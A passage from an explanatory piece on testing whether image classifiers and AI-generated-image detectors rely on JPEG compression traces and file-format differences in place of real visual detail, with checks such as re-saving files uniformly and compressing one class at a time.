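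The test could still miss a cue specific to the malta files. The networks receive every picture shrunk to 256 pixels on its shorter side. This reduces a JPEG block to about 0.6 pixels across in a photograph 3,456 pixels wide, but only to about 3.4 pixels in a file 600 pixels wide. If Jahan and colleagues compressed the large photographs before shrinking them, the networks never received faults like those in the small files. A closer imitation would be to shrink the other photographs to the size of the malta files, compress them with the same quantisation tables, and then prepare them for the networks.

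Results on a separate collection from another city, Dhaka, leave the question slightly open. ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0 recognised only 17% of the malta peel in it. Losing a familiar file trace could cause such a failure, but so could peel that looks different. Jahan and colleagues suggest the second explanation but did not test it. The mango results support it, because no network recognised any of the mango peel from Dhaka, although the original mango pictures had no such peculiarity of file quality.

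### Telling real detail from file traces

Comparing the files' formats, sizes and quantisation tables class by class is a good first check because it doesn't require running a model. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a collection in which all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated pictures shared another, so a program could separate the two classes perfectly from the file headers alone. File extensions are less reliable. Ricker and colleagues left out one generator's pictures because they were JPEG images saved as PNG.

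If the classes were saved differently, the tester can re-save every picture with one encoder and one setting, as *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did. This can change the conclusion of a compression test even when the scores on clean pictures hardly change. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve at JPEG quality 50 on a dataset where the photographs were JPEGs and the generated pictures were PNGs. Re-saving everything at quality 95 changed the overall clean scores of the four detectors tested by at most 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it halved the apparent improvement from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining improvement came from BigGAN, an old generator whose pictures are very small.

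Even with the same final setting, the photographs have been through JPEG twice and the generated pictures once, and Grommelt and colleagues warn that this difference can become a cue. It is safer to start with pictures that have never been compressed. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) took a step in this direction by retraining its detector on PNG files only. The detector then did consistently well on PNG files and on JPEG versions at qualities 95 and 75, so its good results did not depend on a difference between JPEG and PNG files in the training set.

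Next, the tester can compress one class at a time. Suppose a bird classifier was trained on heavily compressed pictures of gulls and clean pictures of terns. If it needs fine detail to tell them apart, compressing new, clean pictures of either bird should produce errors. If it has learned to associate compression with gulls, compressing the terns will make it label them as gulls, but compressing the new gulls will make it more confident in the correct label. Recording the probabilities as well as the labels would reveal shifts too small to change a label.

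Another check is to retrain the classifier on images compressed in the same way as the test images. If most of the errors at mild settings disappear, the classifier was probably relying on traces of how the files were saved, or had not learned to cope with compression. If the errors remain, testing it on images blurred enough to give the same pixel error as JPEG can help show whether lost detail is the cause.
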